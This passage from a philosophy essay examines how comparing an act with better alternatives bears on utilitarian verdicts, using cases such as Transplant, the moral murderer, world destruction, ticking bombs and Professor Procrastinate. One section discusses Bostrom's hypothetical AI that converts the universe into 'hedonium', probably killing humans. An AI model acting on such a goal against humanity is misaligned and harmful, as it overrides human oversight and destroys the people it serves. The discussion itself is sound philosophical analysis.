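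He also admits that people could manipulate a decision by inventing alternatives, and proposes to limit this by ignoring outcomes with very small probabilities. But the proposal does not help the assassin, whose victim is equally likely to be in each of the three places, or the agent at the dam, where the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.7, because none of these probabilities is very small. These cases are a good reason to keep expected utility as the rule for choice, unless one finds Robert's general argument more convincing.

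### The all-or-nothing problem

Adding options can also change the utilitarian's verdict on an act, but it does not change the ranking of the existing options, so the utilitarian never has to say that a new option has made the channel worse than inaction. Ordinary moral judgement is harder to fit to a fixed ranking.

McMahan, in *The Ethics of Giving* (2018), quotes Derek Parfit's case of someone who can do nothing, save a stranger's right arm by making a great sacrifice, or save both the stranger's arms by making the same sacrifice. Joe Horton turned cases like this into what he called the *all-or-nothing problem*. Pummer's *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing* (2019) presents Horton's version, in which two children face a deadly threat. You can do nothing, save one child by sacrificing your arms, or save both by making the same sacrifice.

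Saving neither child seems permissible because the sacrifice is so large, but saving only one seems wrong because saving the other as well would require no further sacrifice. Horton thinks it follows that you ought to save neither child rather than only one. Yet a moral view surely shouldn't discourage someone who is willing to save one child, but not both, from saving one.

These judgements violate β. If you could save only one child, you would be permitted to do so or to do nothing. When you can also save both, doing nothing remains permissible but saving only one does not. An expected-utility agent can't choose this way, because it would be free to take either of the original options only if they had equal expected utility, and saving both would then have higher expected utility than either. A utilitarian who values a child's life above the rescuer's arms avoids the problem by denying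 that you may do nothing, but this requires a sacrifice that most people consider optional.

Horton's own solution makes the duty depend on what you are willing to do. If you are unwilling to give up your arms for either child, you may do nothing. If you are willing to do it for one, you ought to save both, and if you don't save both, you ought to save one. Pummer objects that this implies nobody who makes a sacrifice for others ever goes beyond duty, since being willing to make it already creates the duty. Pummer also objects that the solution can require less of a miser than of someone who was willing to help but in the end didn't.

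Pummer instead rejects the principle that takes Horton from his two judgements to the unwelcome conclusion. The principle is that if one act is permissible and another is wrong, you ought to do the permissible one rather than the wrong one. Pummer imagines two buttons. The first saves a hundred children, and the second saves the same hundred and also prevents another child from losing a foot. Pressing either button drops you into a pit of red-hot coals. Doing nothing seems permissible, and pressing the first button seems wrong, because you could also save the foot without any further harm to yourself. The principle then implies that if you are not going to save the foot, you must let the hundred children die. Pummer finds that absurd, and holds that if you are not going to do the best thing, you are still permitted to do the next best.

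The case against the principle is persuasive because it doesn't depend on why doing nothing is permitted. It also guards against mistaking the discovery of a better option for a reason to do nothing. The better option may show that another act is wrong, but if the agent at the dam won't evacuate or divert the water, opening the channel is still much better than doing nothing.

### Sets with no best option

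Every finite set of options contains one with the highest expected utility, but some infinite sets do not. Suppose the dam has a spillway with settings numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on without end, and that setting n leads to 4 + 1/n expected deaths. Setting 1 leads to 5, setting 2 to 4.5 and setting 10 to 4.1. The agent can reject the channel and inaction, but any setting it picks is wrong by the utilitarian comparison because the next one is better.

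Kowalczyk calls such cases EverBetter Problems, after John Pollock's story of an immortal connoisseur with a bottle of wine that improves every day. If he always waits for a better day, he never drinks it. Pollock thought that any choice is permissible in such cases. Roy Sorensen replied that adding infinitely many options cannot make it as rational to take $1 as to take $2. Contraction consistency (α) supports this reply. If the agent may choose setting 1 from the whole series, then by α it may choose setting 1 when the only other option is setting 2. But it may not, because setting 2 is better, and the same argument rules out every other setting. Kowalczyk would keep α and accept that the agent faces a rational dilemma, in which no choice is permissible.

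Michael Slote concluded instead that an agent need only choose something good enough. Kowalczyk answers with Thomas Hurka's distinction between two kinds of standard. If the standard is fixed in advance, no option may meet it. An agent that accepts at most four expected deaths must do the best it can when every setting exceeds four, just as it would without the standard. If the standard is a percentage of the best attainable result, it requires a scale with a natural zero, which expected utility lacks. The agent could instead accept any setting whose expected deaths are within 0.1 of the limit, which would allow setting 10 and everything above it. But this gives no guidance when there is no limit, as in a choice among $1, $2, $3 and so on.

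Kowalczyk traces this problem to sets that are not *compact*, meaning that a series of options can grow without limit or get ever closer to something that is not itself an option. An infinite set need not have this problem. If the engineers could also use a final setting with exactly four expected deaths, the set would still be infinite, but that setting would be the best. A valve that can stop anywhere from fully shut to fully open, including both ends, also has infinitely many positions, but at least one is the best if the expected number of deaths changes continuously as the valve turns.

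## Whether better alternatives answer the moral objection

Critics of utilitarianism often describe an atrocity that would do more good than harm, and say that a utilitarian has to approve of it. In full, the argument is:

1. According to utilitarianism, an act is right if and only if no available act has a better outcome.
2. In the case described, the atrocity has a better outcome than doing nothing.
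3. Nothing else the agent could do has a better outcome than the atrocity.
4. So utilitarianism implies that the atrocity is right.
5. But the atrocity is wrong.
6. So utilitarianism is false.

Critics often leave out the premise that no other option would be better, and without it their argument is invalid. A utilitarian can therefore reply that the agent had a better option. How well this reply answers the objection depends on the case.

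### Transplant

The most famous case is *Transplant*. In Judith Jarvis Thomson's version, quoted by Econlib (2013), five patients will die unless they get organs today. Two need a lung each, two need a kidney each and the fifth needs a heart. A healthy young man with the right blood type has come in for his yearly check-up. The surgeon asks whether he will give up his life for the patients, and he declines. Everyone Thomson asked said the surgeon is not permitted to operate without the man's consent, even though operating would lead to one death instead of five.

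The surgeon may have a third option. The patient who needs a heart has the two lungs and two kidneys that the other four need. If his organs match and he dies in time, or agrees to die now, the other four survive and so does the young man. This option also leads to one death, so a utilitarian who counts only deaths must rank it equal to killing the young man, which is then still right. The killing is wrong only if an alternative is better. This one probably is, because the young man is likely to live longer than someone with a transplanted heart. But a critic can remove the option by supposing that the patients' organs do not match one another's.

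Chappell makes a different reply in *Counterexamples to Consequentialism* (2012). A surgeon who kills a patient for his organs is reckless, because she almost certainly isn't justified in believing that the usual bad effects won't follow. Suppose that if the killing were discovered, 200 people would die because they were too afraid to see a doctor. The operation saves four lives on balance, so it is worse than doing nothing if the chance of discovery is above 2%. This reply doesn't need a third option, because it denies that the killing is better than inaction.

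A commenter on Chappell's post objected that if hospitals that harvested organs would save more lives, utilitarians should welcome the end of the public's trust in hospitals, not defend it. Chappell answered that such hospitals would not save more lives, because people aren't self-sacrificing enough to visit a hospital that might kill them without warning.

Defenders of utilitarianism distinguish *naive* from *prudent* utilitarians. A naive utilitarian acts on a first rough calculation, as the surgeon might. A prudent utilitarian accepts the same criterion of rightness but also considers how often people who reach such conclusions are mistaken. If only one in a hundred surgeons who thought a killing would be for the best were right, any surgeon who thought so would have strong evidence against her own estimate and would do better to follow a rule against killing patients. Prudence explains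 why utilitarian surgeons should not behave like the one in Transplant, but the criterion still implies that the one surgeon in a hundred whose estimate was correct would have acted rightly by killing.

### The moral murderer

In *The Moral Murderer*, which Chappell discusses in the same post, Eduardo Rivera-López designed a case to avoid this kind of reply. He accepts that a good counterexample must leave ordinary causes and effects in place and must not undermine useful institutions. He starts from highly inconclusive evidence that each execution of a murderer saves 18 lives by deterring other murders. If that were true and widely known, a utilitarian might do good by committing a single heinous murder in Oklahoma in order to be executed for it.

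The murder kills the victim, and an execution, which has probability q, kills the murderer but saves 18 lives. If only deaths count, the expected net number of lives saved is 18q − q − 1, or 17q − 1, which is above zero when q is more than about 6%. If execution is certain, the plan saves a net 16 lives.

Chappell accepts that the murder could be worth committing in such a world, but doubts that it could be the best thing a committed utilitarian could do. Wilkinson's donor could prevent a death from malaria for $2,000, so $32,000 would save 16 lives without a murder. For a person with $32,000 to give, this better alternative fully answers the claim that utilitarianism makes the murder right.

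Rivera-López replies that Tom, the moral murderer, still does more good than most people, even if he could and should do better. Consequentialists must therefore think him less blameworthy than an average person who neither murders nor gives much away. The better alternative doesn't change this. By menu independence, adding the donation to Tom's options leaves the murder ranked above doing nothing, so a utilitarian can say that Tom acted wrongly but must add that doing nothing would have been worse.

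Chappell has two answers. First, an ordinary life may do more good than it seems to, through work, friends and children, and execution would end all of it, so the murder may not be better than inaction. He admits that this is less convincing if Tom is already dying. Second, he separates the value of the act from the character of the agent. Someone who would rather kill than achieve the same good harmlessly shows malice, and may deserve more blame than a person who does nothing. This is plausible about Tom if he knew he could have given the money, but it doesn't apply to someone who looked for a harmless way to save as many lives and couldn't find one.

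### Santa Claus and the null policy

In *The Third Alternative*, Yudkowsky (2007) applies this reply to the lie that Santa Claus exists. Some parents defend the lie by arguing that it gives children a sense of wonder and makes them behave well. Yudkowsky answers that even if the lie is better than the "null policy" of doing nothing, it may not be the best policy. Parents could inspire wonder with science fiction or a Space Shuttle launch, and could encourage good behaviour with praise instead of a bribe. Yudkowsky thinks people often defend a dubious policy by comparing it with doing nothing because they do not want to find a better one. He suggests asking whether one would be glad to find a better policy, and spending five minutes by the clock looking for one.

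Several commenters on *The Third Alternative* pointed out that parents can both tell children about Santa and take them to a rocket launch. Yudkowsky replied that parents have limited time, and that the Santa story is itself harmful because bribing children interferes with their learning to be good for its own sake. The reply is reasonable, but the commenters' point matters in more serious cases, because options can often be combined and the best combination may include the objectionable act.

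Commenters in the same discussion turned to the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. One commenter said that in real life you try to stop the trolley instead of choosing whom it hits. Another answered that you should flip the switch first and then make an extraordinary effort to stop it. If the effort is likely to fail, this may well be better than trying to stop the trolley while it heads for the five.

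Yudkowsky also claims that if we really need the benefit of a noble lie, we can construct another way to get it. This is easy to believe when the benefit is a child's sense of wonder, which has many sources. But the five patients in Transplant need particular organs by the end of the day, and thinking for five minutes may not reveal another way to get them.

### World destruction and replacement

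The atrocity so far has been a single killing, but Knutsson (2017) discusses cases in which someone can kill everybody. He defines *negative utilitarianism* as the view that only suffering counts and that an act is right if and only if it results in at least as little suffering as any other available act. *Traditional utilitarianism* subtracts suffering from positive well-being and holds that an act is right if and only if no available act results in a greater sum.

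According to the *world destruction argument*, negative utilitarianism implies that anyone who could painlessly kill all sentient beings should do so. The Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius raised this objection in 1955 against a view of his own, and R. N. Smart published an English version in 1958. Philosophers have often treated it as a reason to prefer traditional utilitarianism. Knutsson answers that traditional utilitarians face a *replacement argument* that is at least as strong. Traditional utilitarianism implies that it would be right to kill everyone and replace them with new beings whose total well-being would be only slightly greater than ours would have been.

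Both definitions compare an act with every other available act, so both kinds of utilitarian can look for a better alternative. Negative utilitarians are less likely to find one, because no option can lead to less than zero suffering. If killing everyone would end all suffering for good, nothing else could be better. Knutsson describes a paradise in which people would still suffer briefly and mildly from time to time. If they could abolish this last suffering and go on living, that option would only tie with killing everyone at zero suffering, so killing everyone would still be right by the negative utilitarian's criterion.

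A negative utilitarian must therefore deny that the killing would end all suffering. Knutsson gives several reasons to doubt that it would. If only humans died, wild animals would go on suffering with no one to help them. If all sentient life on Earth died, beings that suffer could evolve again, and humans would not be there to reduce suffering elsewhere in the universe. But if humans survive, they may spread suffering through space. Nobody knows how these possibilities balance out, so they give the negative utilitarian only a tentative reason to spare the world.

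Traditional utilitarians can more easily answer the objection by pointing to a better alternative, because a happier outcome is always conceivable. They can propose creating the new beings and leaving the existing ones alive, which would be better than replacement if there were resources for both. But if the new beings could make better use of all the resources the existing ones need, replacement would still produce more happiness.

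Traditional utilitarianism also sometimes recommends killing everyone when negative utilitarianism does not. Suppose leaving humanity alone would result in 100 units of happiness and 40 of suffering, while killing and replacing everyone would result in 1,000 of happiness and 400 of suffering. Happiness minus suffering rises from 60 to 600, but suffering is ten times as great, so the negative utilitarian would leave humanity alone. Knutsson uses cases like this to deny that negative utilitarianism is the more murderous theory. He concludes only that elimination arguments are no reason to prefer traditional utilitarianism, so they could still be a good reason to reject both theories.

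Ajantaival (2023), in *Varieties of minimalist moral views*, replies to a related charge. *Minimalist* views hold that outcomes are better only because they contain less of what is bad, and critics allege that such views recommend murdering people, or failing to save them, to spare them future suffering. Ajantaival points out that one can hold a minimalist view of value without being a consequentialist, for example by combining it with duties not to harm, a commitment to being virtuous, or rules that everyone could agree on. This is a good defence of minimalist views in general, but it gives up consequentialism, the criterion of rightness that the objection was aimed at.

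Ajantaival also defends consequentialist versions. One can hold that violence is bad in itself, or that death is bad for a person even if it prevents her from suffering. These additions make a murder harder to justify, but a consequentialist who counts murders among the things to minimise must still accept a murder that would prevent enough others. He finally proposes *multi-level consequentialism*, which recommends following reliable rules such as respect for autonomy and nonviolence, and estimating consequences case by case only in rare, critical situations. He thinks permitting murder would lead to conflict and make the worst futures more likely.

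Knutsson had already argued that this approach, which he calls indirect act-utilitarianism, does not answer elimination arguments. The approach keeps the act-utilitarian criterion, so killing everyone could still be right even for someone whose best policy was never to consider it. It might also be best for a few people, such as a president or a dictator, to be prepared to kill everyone in special circumstances. A decision about the fate of all life is surely one of the critical situations in which people should calculate under this approach. Ajantaival's reply works better for ordinary murders, where experience gives good grounds for trusting the rule.

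### Leaving one galaxy

In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom imagines an AI that acts on hedonistic utilitarianism and converts the accessible universe into "hedonium", matter organised to produce as much pleasure as possible. Humans would probably die, since simulating human brains is not the most efficient way to produce pleasure. Bostrom would prefer a compromise that sets aside the Milky Way for humans and other animals and converts everything else. A hundred billion galaxies would still be used to produce pleasure, so the result would be almost as good "in fractional terms".

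A strict maximiser ranks the compromise below total conversion, even though it looks like the better alternative that the traditional utilitarian needs. If each galaxy could hold the same amount of pleasure, the compromise would give up about one part in a hundred billion of the total, but by the utilitarian comparison any shortfall makes it wrong. Bostrom recognises this, and says that preferring the compromise means not always putting moral permissibility first, but is consistent with giving morality great weight.

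Olle Häggström disputes even that in *Superintelligence odds and ends II* (2014). The other galaxies turn out the same under either option, so he thinks they are irrelevant to the choice. The options differ only within the Milky Way, which might hold 10^24 thriving beings under one and 10^45 even happier ones under the other. If hedonistic utilitarianism is true, choosing the smaller number would be far worse than every other immoral act in history. He compares the appeal to fractions to excusing a murder on the ground that seven billion people are still alive. Yet he shares Bostrom's preference for keeping the Milky Way, and says he does not know what he would do.

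Häggström is right about what the maximiser must say. The compromise appeals to people who are not certain that hedonistic utilitarianism is true, or who think that the living have claims of their own. For them, respecting other moral views is worth giving up one galaxy in a hundred billion. Their reason for sparing humanity comes from those other views, so it can't be part of a defence of pure utilitarianism.

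A pure utilitarian can still favour the compromise for practical reasons. Knutsson says that both kinds of utilitarian have strong reasons to cooperate with people who hold other values, and that an agent who kills everyone may have to expect similar agents elsewhere to do things it would hate. A utilitarian might also benefit from promising in advance to leave existing beings alone, because others would then have less reason to fight her. But these reasons depend on the situation. A dictator who already controls the Earth, has made no promises and has nothing to fear may gain nothing by compromising.

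### Stipulating the alternatives away

A critic can always describe a case in which the atrocity is the best available act, so the utilitarian can't answer by naming a better one. In Transplant, nobody will find out, the patients can't donate to one another and no other organs will arrive. In the replacement argument, no galaxy can be spared without some loss of happiness. These cases matter even if they never happen, because utilitarianism is supposed to give the correct verdict on possible cases as well as actual ones.

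The appeal to better alternatives can thus reassure someone who worries that utilitarian surgeons will kill their patients, but not someone who thinks the surgeon would wrong the young man even if killing him were the only way to save the five. Utilitarians have two main answers to this second objection.

One response is to accept that the surgeon should kill the young man to save the five. Chappell imagines the voice of God assuring the surgeon that nobody will ever find out and no long-run harm will follow. He calls the killing a bitter pill to swallow, but says he has no trouble endorsing it after vividly imagining the lives of the five. One can defend this view by imagining that none of the six people knows which of them is healthy. Each would have a five-in-six chance of surviving with the operation and a one-in-six chance without it, so all six would want the surgeon to operate. But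 the young man does know, and he has refused. Critics deny that a choice he would have made in ignorance overrides his actual refusal.

The verdict is harder to accept when the victims are everyone alive. Knutsson quotes Torbjörn Tännsjö, a traditional utilitarian who looks forward to wiser and happier beings taking our place. But Tännsjö may have a gradual and peaceful replacement in mind, and Knutsson knows of no passage where Tännsjö defends killing people to bring it about. Knutsson thinks killing to prevent suffering is easier to justify than killing to create happiness. His examples include putting down injured animals and a police officer shooting someone who is about to kill members of the public. These examples give limited support to world destruction, which would also kill people who threaten nobody and want to go on living.

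The other answer is to distrust the intuition. People form their aversion to killing in a world where it is almost always disastrous, and in *Objections to Consequentialism* (2014) Chappell argues that stipulating that an act is for the best does not undo the aversion. A commenter on his earlier post applied this to the moral murderer, saying that most people who judge the case do not really believe that an execution saves 18 lives. If so, they are judging a murder that does more harm than good, which a utilitarian would also condemn.

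But some people accept the stipulation in Transplant and still reject the killing, saying that the young man has a right not to be killed however many lives it would save. The argument from unreliable intuitions doesn't show that they have misunderstood the case. It also applies to intuitions that favour utilitarianism. If we can't trust our judgement about a surgeon who is certain of the consequences, it is unclear why we should trust it about Jim, who is just as certain that Pedro will shoot. Utilitarians who discount strange cases should do so even when the cases favour their theory, and should rest the theory on more general arguments.

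### Proportionality and necessity

Philosophers who reject utilitarianism also ask whether a harmful act was the best available. In the ethics of self-defence and war, Jeff McMahan and others distinguish two requirements. *Proportionality* compares a harmful act with not acting, and requires that the harm it does is not excessive relative to the harm it prevents. *Necessity* compares the act with other ways of preventing the same harm. If the only options considered are acting and not acting, we can judge at most whether the act is proportionate.

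Suppose a man attacks a woman, and she has a 90% chance of dying if she does nothing. Shooting him would kill him and reduce her risk to 1%. Locking herself in another room would hurt nobody and leave her with a 5% risk. If both lives count equally, shooting leads to 1.01 expected deaths and doing nothing leads to 0.9, so a utilitarian who counted only these deaths would tell her not to shoot even if she couldn't reach the other room. Most people think she may shoot in that case, because the attacker has made himself *liable* to defensive harm, meaning he has lost his usual right against it.

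If his death counts for a fraction w of hers, the figures are:

| Option | Weighted expected deaths | Shooting is better if |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.9 | w is below 0.89 |
| Lock the door | 0.05 | w is below 0.04 |
| Shoot | w + 0.01 | – |

If w is 0.2, shooting is proportionate but not necessary. Now suppose the lock is weak, so hiding leaves her with a 60% risk. Shooting is then better if w is below 0.59, so at 0.2 it is both proportionate and necessary. Seth Lazar's account of necessity has the same structure: a defender may do more harm than the least harmful option would only if the extra protection she gains justifies the extra harm.

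Proportionality compares an act with doing nothing, and necessity compares it with all the alternatives. If doing nothing is one of those alternatives, a disproportionate act is also unnecessary, so proportionality looks like a part of necessity. This does not follow on every definition of the terms. McMahan separates *narrow* proportionality, which concerns harm to people who are liable to some harm, from *wide* proportionality, which concerns harm to people who are not. McMahan also holds that an attacker is not liable to unnecessary harm, while Joanna Firth and Jonathan Quong argue that an attacker can be liable to such harm and still have a humanitarian claim against it.

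The villagers at the dam are not liable to any harm, so opening the channel is proportionate only if a death the agent causes counts less than six times as much as one it allows. If the agent can carry out the evacuation that leaves 20 people behind, opening the channel is unnecessary even if the two kinds of death count equally. Someone who thinks that killing is more than six times as bad as letting die will object to opening the channel whether or not evacuation is possible. Many people similarly think that the killing in Transplant, where the young man threatens nobody, is disproportionate whatever other options the surgeon has.

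### Last resort

Just war theory applies a form of the necessity requirement to governments, which may go to war only as a *last resort*. Michael Walzer, whose *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) is a central work in the field, has pointed out that this requirement, taken literally, would rule out every war. A government can always try something else, such as another diplomatic note or meeting, so it never reaches the last resort, or never knows that it has.

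The usual response is to require only that no reasonable alternative to war remains. A further meeting then counts against going to war only if its prospects are good enough, allowing for what the enemy may do in the meantime. The order in which a government tries things matters much less under this requirement. A government need not try a measure it has good reason to think hopeless. Having tried everything else also does not by itself justify a war, since fighting may still be worse than giving in. Measures that sound peaceful can be very harmful too, and a long blockade may kill more civilians than a short war.

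### Ticking bombs

Unlike critics of utilitarianism, defenders of torture use stipulation to show that a drastic act can be right. Henry Shue discusses the standard example in his article *Torture* (1978). A fanatic has hidden a nuclear device in Paris, there is no time to evacuate the city, and the only hope of finding the device is to torture him. This leaves torture and the destruction of Paris as the only options. Shue concedes that he sees no way to deny that torture would be permissible in a case exactly like this, but he warns against drawing conclusions about real cases from artificial ones.

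In later work he explained that the example assumes the interrogators have the right man, the prisoner will tell the truth promptly under torture, and torture will remain a rare exception. Each assumption raises the expected value of torturing him. If there is only a one-in-ten chance that the prisoner is the bomber, and a one-in-ten chance that the bomber would reveal the location in time, torture has at most a one-in-a-hundred chance of saving the city. With a city at stake, an expected-utility agent might still torture him if it had no other option. But it would prefer another use of the interrogators' time, such as searching or following other suspects, if that had even a slightly better chance of success.

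David Luban, in *Liberalism, Torture, and the Ticking Bomb* (2005), objects that the example also presents torture as a single decision in an emergency. Effective torture would take interrogators whom the government had trained before the emergency. The government must therefore decide whether to maintain a practice of torture, with officials who are used to it and will be tempted to extend it to less urgent cases. A utilitarian can agree with Luban, because the practice causes harms that the example leaves out. Someone who thinks torture is always wrong can agree too, but will add that the prisoner's claim against torture does not depend on those harms.

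## What counts as an available option

Luban's objection to the ticking bomb example changes the option under discussion from torturing one prisoner to maintaining a practice of torture. The two descriptions can lead to opposite verdicts, and the expected-utility formula does not specify which one to use. Utilitarianism also requires an act to be at least as good as everything else the agent could do, and it is unclear how anyone could check this.

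### Chappell's argument

The Chappell who wrote *Option Ranges* (a different philosopher from the Chappell who defends the utilitarian verdict on Transplant) thinks that nobody could check it. The target is act consequentialism, the view that one should always do the act with the best consequences. Chappell argues in five steps:

1. Every option set is indefinitely large.
2. So an agent of finite intelligence cannot know the result of comparing all the options in it.
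3. So such an agent can never know that an act is the best one available.
4. So such an agent can never apply the act consequentialist's criterion of rightness.
5. So act consequentialism is an empty theory.

The first step rests on the idea that between any two similar possibilities there is a third, which resembles each of them more than they resemble each other. For example, between opening the relief channel for one hour and opening it for two, the agent could open it for ninety minutes. Chappell also describes a paralysed man who can only move one finger or keep it still, but who could spend a month tapping out the *Iliad* in Morse code. An agent with only two physical movements can therefore choose from a great many acts.

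This step is plausible, but it doesn't guarantee that any of the extra options is good. Chappell points out that an option set could contain only forbidden acts and endless variations on them. The men in the lifeboat had countless ways to kill Parker and countless ways to wait, and perhaps none would have saved everyone.

The second step is weaker. An engineer may be able to prove that a valve is best left fully open, even though it has infinitely many other positions. In reply to a similar example about the end point of a line, Chappell says that nobody can give such a proof for a whole set of options. But an agent can sometimes rule out indefinitely many options at once. If evacuating the valley leads to eight expected deaths, every act that is certain to kill more than eight people is worse, however many such acts there are. The agent still cannot rule out that some act it has never thought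 of would kill fewer. A finite set can also contain unknown options, so the size of the set is not the main problem.

John Skorupski objected that common sense sometimes identifies the best option. For example, if a bomb in the building is about to explode, it is best to leave immediately. Chappell answers that we know leaving is right, given our information, but not that it is best, because someone may have booby-trapped the exits or put a larger bomb outside. These possibilities concern the consequences of leaving, not the number of options, and would be just as worrying if the people inside had only two options. A consequentialist can deal with them by judging acts by their expected consequences, since a booby trap is unlikely and the bomb is certain.

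When Chappell asks whose expectations count, he considers only a fallible agent's and an all-knowing observer's, leaving out the expectations that the available evidence supports. Given their evidence, the rescuers in the miners case should block neither shaft, even if one of them has a strong hunch about shaft A and an all-knowing observer could tell them where the miners are. But appealing to evidence doesn't help the agent compare every possible act, so it doesn't change the second step.

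Another solution is to look for the best option the agent can find in the time available, as John O'Neill suggested, or with an acceptable amount of computation, as Herbert Simon proposed. Chappell objects that the agent must then find the best time limit as well as the best option. That is a problem for an agent that insists on proving its time limit is the best, but most people manage with a rough one.

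The fourth step does not account for the fact that one better option is enough to make an act wrong. An agent that knows evacuation would lead to 8 expected deaths and opening the channel would lead to 50 knows that opening the channel is not the best option, even if it knows nothing about the rest of the set. Similarly, a chess player can rarely prove that a move is the best but can often see that it is a blunder, and nobody concludes that "the best move" is an empty phrase. The criterion is therefore much easier to use for condemning acts than for approving them.

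Chappell accepts that people can pick the highest-scoring act from a short list, but doubts that they should unless the list is complete or contains only options that a wise person would take seriously. Chappell ends by accusing consequentialists who discuss eating cabin boys or killing infant Hitlers of choosing their lists to suit the verdicts they want, as Dudley and the Nazi doctor did. The accusation is fair when someone uses such an example to justify a drastic act in real life, but has less force when a critic stipulates the options to test what a theory implies.

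### Versions of the same act

A list can also mislead by how it describes the acts on it. Chappell notes that people can salute a flag sincerely or sarcastically, and that nobody can know in advance which such details will matter. In the 1960s, Lars Bergström and Hector-Neri Castañeda found a related problem that arises even for someone who knows all the facts.

Castañeda argued that utilitarianism contradicts itself. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), the best thing a teacher can do on a warm day is open the window and shut the door. It seems to follow that he ought to do each, which would make each better than any alternative, including the other. Bergström answered that opening the window and shutting the door are not alternatives, because the teacher can do both.

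But alternatives can conflict in other ways. *Maximalism vs. Omnism about Permissibility* (Portmore 2016) describes a person with a bag of cookies. The best thing to do is to open the bag and eat just one, but once the bag was open, this person would eat them all and get sick. Opening the bag is therefore worse than leaving it shut, while opening it and eating just one is better. If both comparisons count, this person ought to leave the bag shut and also ought to open it and eat one.

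Portmore derives a contradiction from three claims:

- When only consequences matter, an act is permissible if and only if no other option has better consequences.
- If an act is permissible, so is anything one must do in doing it.
- An act can have the best consequences even though something one must do in doing it does not.

The first claim implies that opening the bag and eating one cookie is permissible, and the second then implies that opening the bag is permissible. But opening the bag has worse consequences than leaving it shut, so the first claim also implies that opening it is not permissible. Portmore's solution is *maximalism*, which applies the test of best consequences only to fully specified courses of action, such as opening the bag, eating one cookie and putting the rest away. Opening the bag is then permissible because it is part of a permissible course.

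Gustafsson's *Binary act consequentialism* (2024) defends the opposite solution, which it traces to Bentham. An act is right if and only if its outcome is no worse than the outcome of not doing it. This looks like a defence of two-option framing. Suppose the agent at the dam has time to open the channel or evacuate the valley, but not both, and is in fact about to do nothing. If it didn't open the channel, it would do nothing and expect 300 deaths, so by Gustafsson's test it ought to open the channel. By the same test, it also ought to evacuate the valley.

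Jacob Ross objects that such a theory recommends terrible acts. In his example, a granddaughter has asked for water, and her grandfather is about to give her arsenic by mistake. He could instead give her bleach, which would injure her permanently but not kill her. On such a theory, he ought to give her bleach, since it is better than what he would otherwise give her. Gustafsson replies that a grandfather who does so still acts wrongly, because he fails to give her water. He avoids all wrongdoing only by giving her water, and if he did that, it would no longer be true that he ought to give her bleach. Similarly, at the dam, an agent that was going to evacuate would act wrongly by opening the channel instead.

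Gustafsson's theory therefore gives little support to comparing a drastic act only with inaction, because it requires a separate comparison for everything the agent could do, and only the best course passes them all. Gustafsson's main argument for the theory is that an act ought to be done if and only if not doing it is wrong. "Not opening the channel" isn't a fully specified course, so a maximalist needs a second rule to explain why that is wrong. This makes maximalism more complicated, but it is easier to accept than the claim that a grandfather ought to give a child bleach.

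### Professor Procrastinate

Whether an act is a good idea can depend on what the person would do next. Holly Smith published the standard example in 1978, and Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter discussed a version of it in an influential 1986 article. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, a graduate student asks Professor Procrastinate to comment on a paper before a job talk. If she agrees and writes the comments, the student will get a first-rate job. If she declines, the student will ask someone else, receive mediocre comments and get a second-rate job. If she agrees and writes nothing, the student will get no job. She is able to write the comments, but if she agreed, she would freely choose not to.

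According to *actualism*, she ought to decline, because declining would in fact turn out better than agreeing. According to *possibilism*, she ought to agree, because agreeing is part of the best course of action she could follow. The two sides can agree about everything she is able to do, but they disagree about which of these things count as options in deciding what she ought to do.

Possibilism can require someone to take the first step towards the worst outcome. The professor ought to agree even if the student would commit suicide after getting no job. Possibilists reply that the professor also has a conditional obligation to decline, given that she won't write the comments. Actualism seems to let people escape their obligations by having a bad character. The encyclopedia describes a murderer who will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today. He could easily kill nobody on either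 day, but by the actualist's standard he ought to kill someone today.

Jackson and Pargetter are actualists, but they make obligations relative to a set of options. *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009) quotes them as writing that the right set "depends on exactly which question you want the answer to". If the question is whether to agree, the professor ought to decline. If the question is which whole course of action to follow, she ought to agree and write the comments. She can't both decline and agree, but *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) quotes their explanation of how she can still do everything she ought. If she agreed and wrote the comments, it would be false that she would agree and write nothing, so she would have had no obligation to decline. A drawback of this view is that someone who ought to agree and write may have no obligation to agree.

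### An official who would not finish

Suppose an official can either open the relief channel or order an evacuation. If she carried the evacuation through, the expected number of deaths would be 8. But she would call it off when the residents began to complain, after moving only the two hospital patients, and by then it would be too late to open the channel. Both patients would die and the other 998 people would still be below the dam, so the expected number of deaths would be 2 + 0.3 × 998 = 301.4.

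| Course of action | Expected deaths |
|---|---|
| Order the evacuation and finish it | 8 |
| Open the channel | 50 |
| Do nothing | 300 |
| Order the evacuation and abandon it | 301.4 |

The actualist concludes that she should open the channel, which would kill fifty villagers she could have spared by persevering with an evacuation. The possibilist concludes that she should order the evacuation, which would lead to slightly more expected deaths than doing nothing.

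Actualists and possibilists disagree about this case because the obstacle is her own weakness. If the bus drivers were going to refuse to work, she could not complete the evacuation, and both would agree that she should open the channel. If she had a deputy who would finish the evacuation just as well, both would agree that she may hand it over.

In the same 1978 work, Holly Smith proposed a stricter test of ability, by which a person can do something later only if she would do it if she now wanted to. By this test, completing the evacuation is an option if the official, having resolved tonight to complete it, would persist despite tomorrow's complaints, but not if she would give up whatever she resolved. The test is sensible for someone listing options, since there is little point in including a course of action that no present decision can secure.

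An expected-utility agent can also treat its own perseverance as uncertain. If the official has a probability q of finishing the evacuation, ordering it leads to 8q + 301.4(1 − q) expected deaths, which is below 50 when q is above about 86%. This calculation resembles actualism because it treats her later choices as events to predict. It determines what she should do tonight, but it doesn't excuse her for being someone who would abandon the evacuation, since possibilists are right that she could have finished it.

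### What an option has to be

Decision theorists need a general account of what belongs in the rows of a table. Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, sets out several requirements, which he finds attractive but does not claim to prove:

- *Ability:* an option must be something that a decision open to the agent would make true.
- *Cover:* for anything the agent could bring about, there must be an option that would bring it about.
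- *Maximality:* no option may entail another.
- *Deliberational Certainty:* the agent must be able to become rationally certain of an option just by deciding on it.

Without Ability, the theory could recommend that a hiker at a fork in the path fly away. Without Cover, a decision table could leave out the left-hand path. Maximality excludes "raise a hand" from a table that already contains "raise the left hand" and "raise the right hand".

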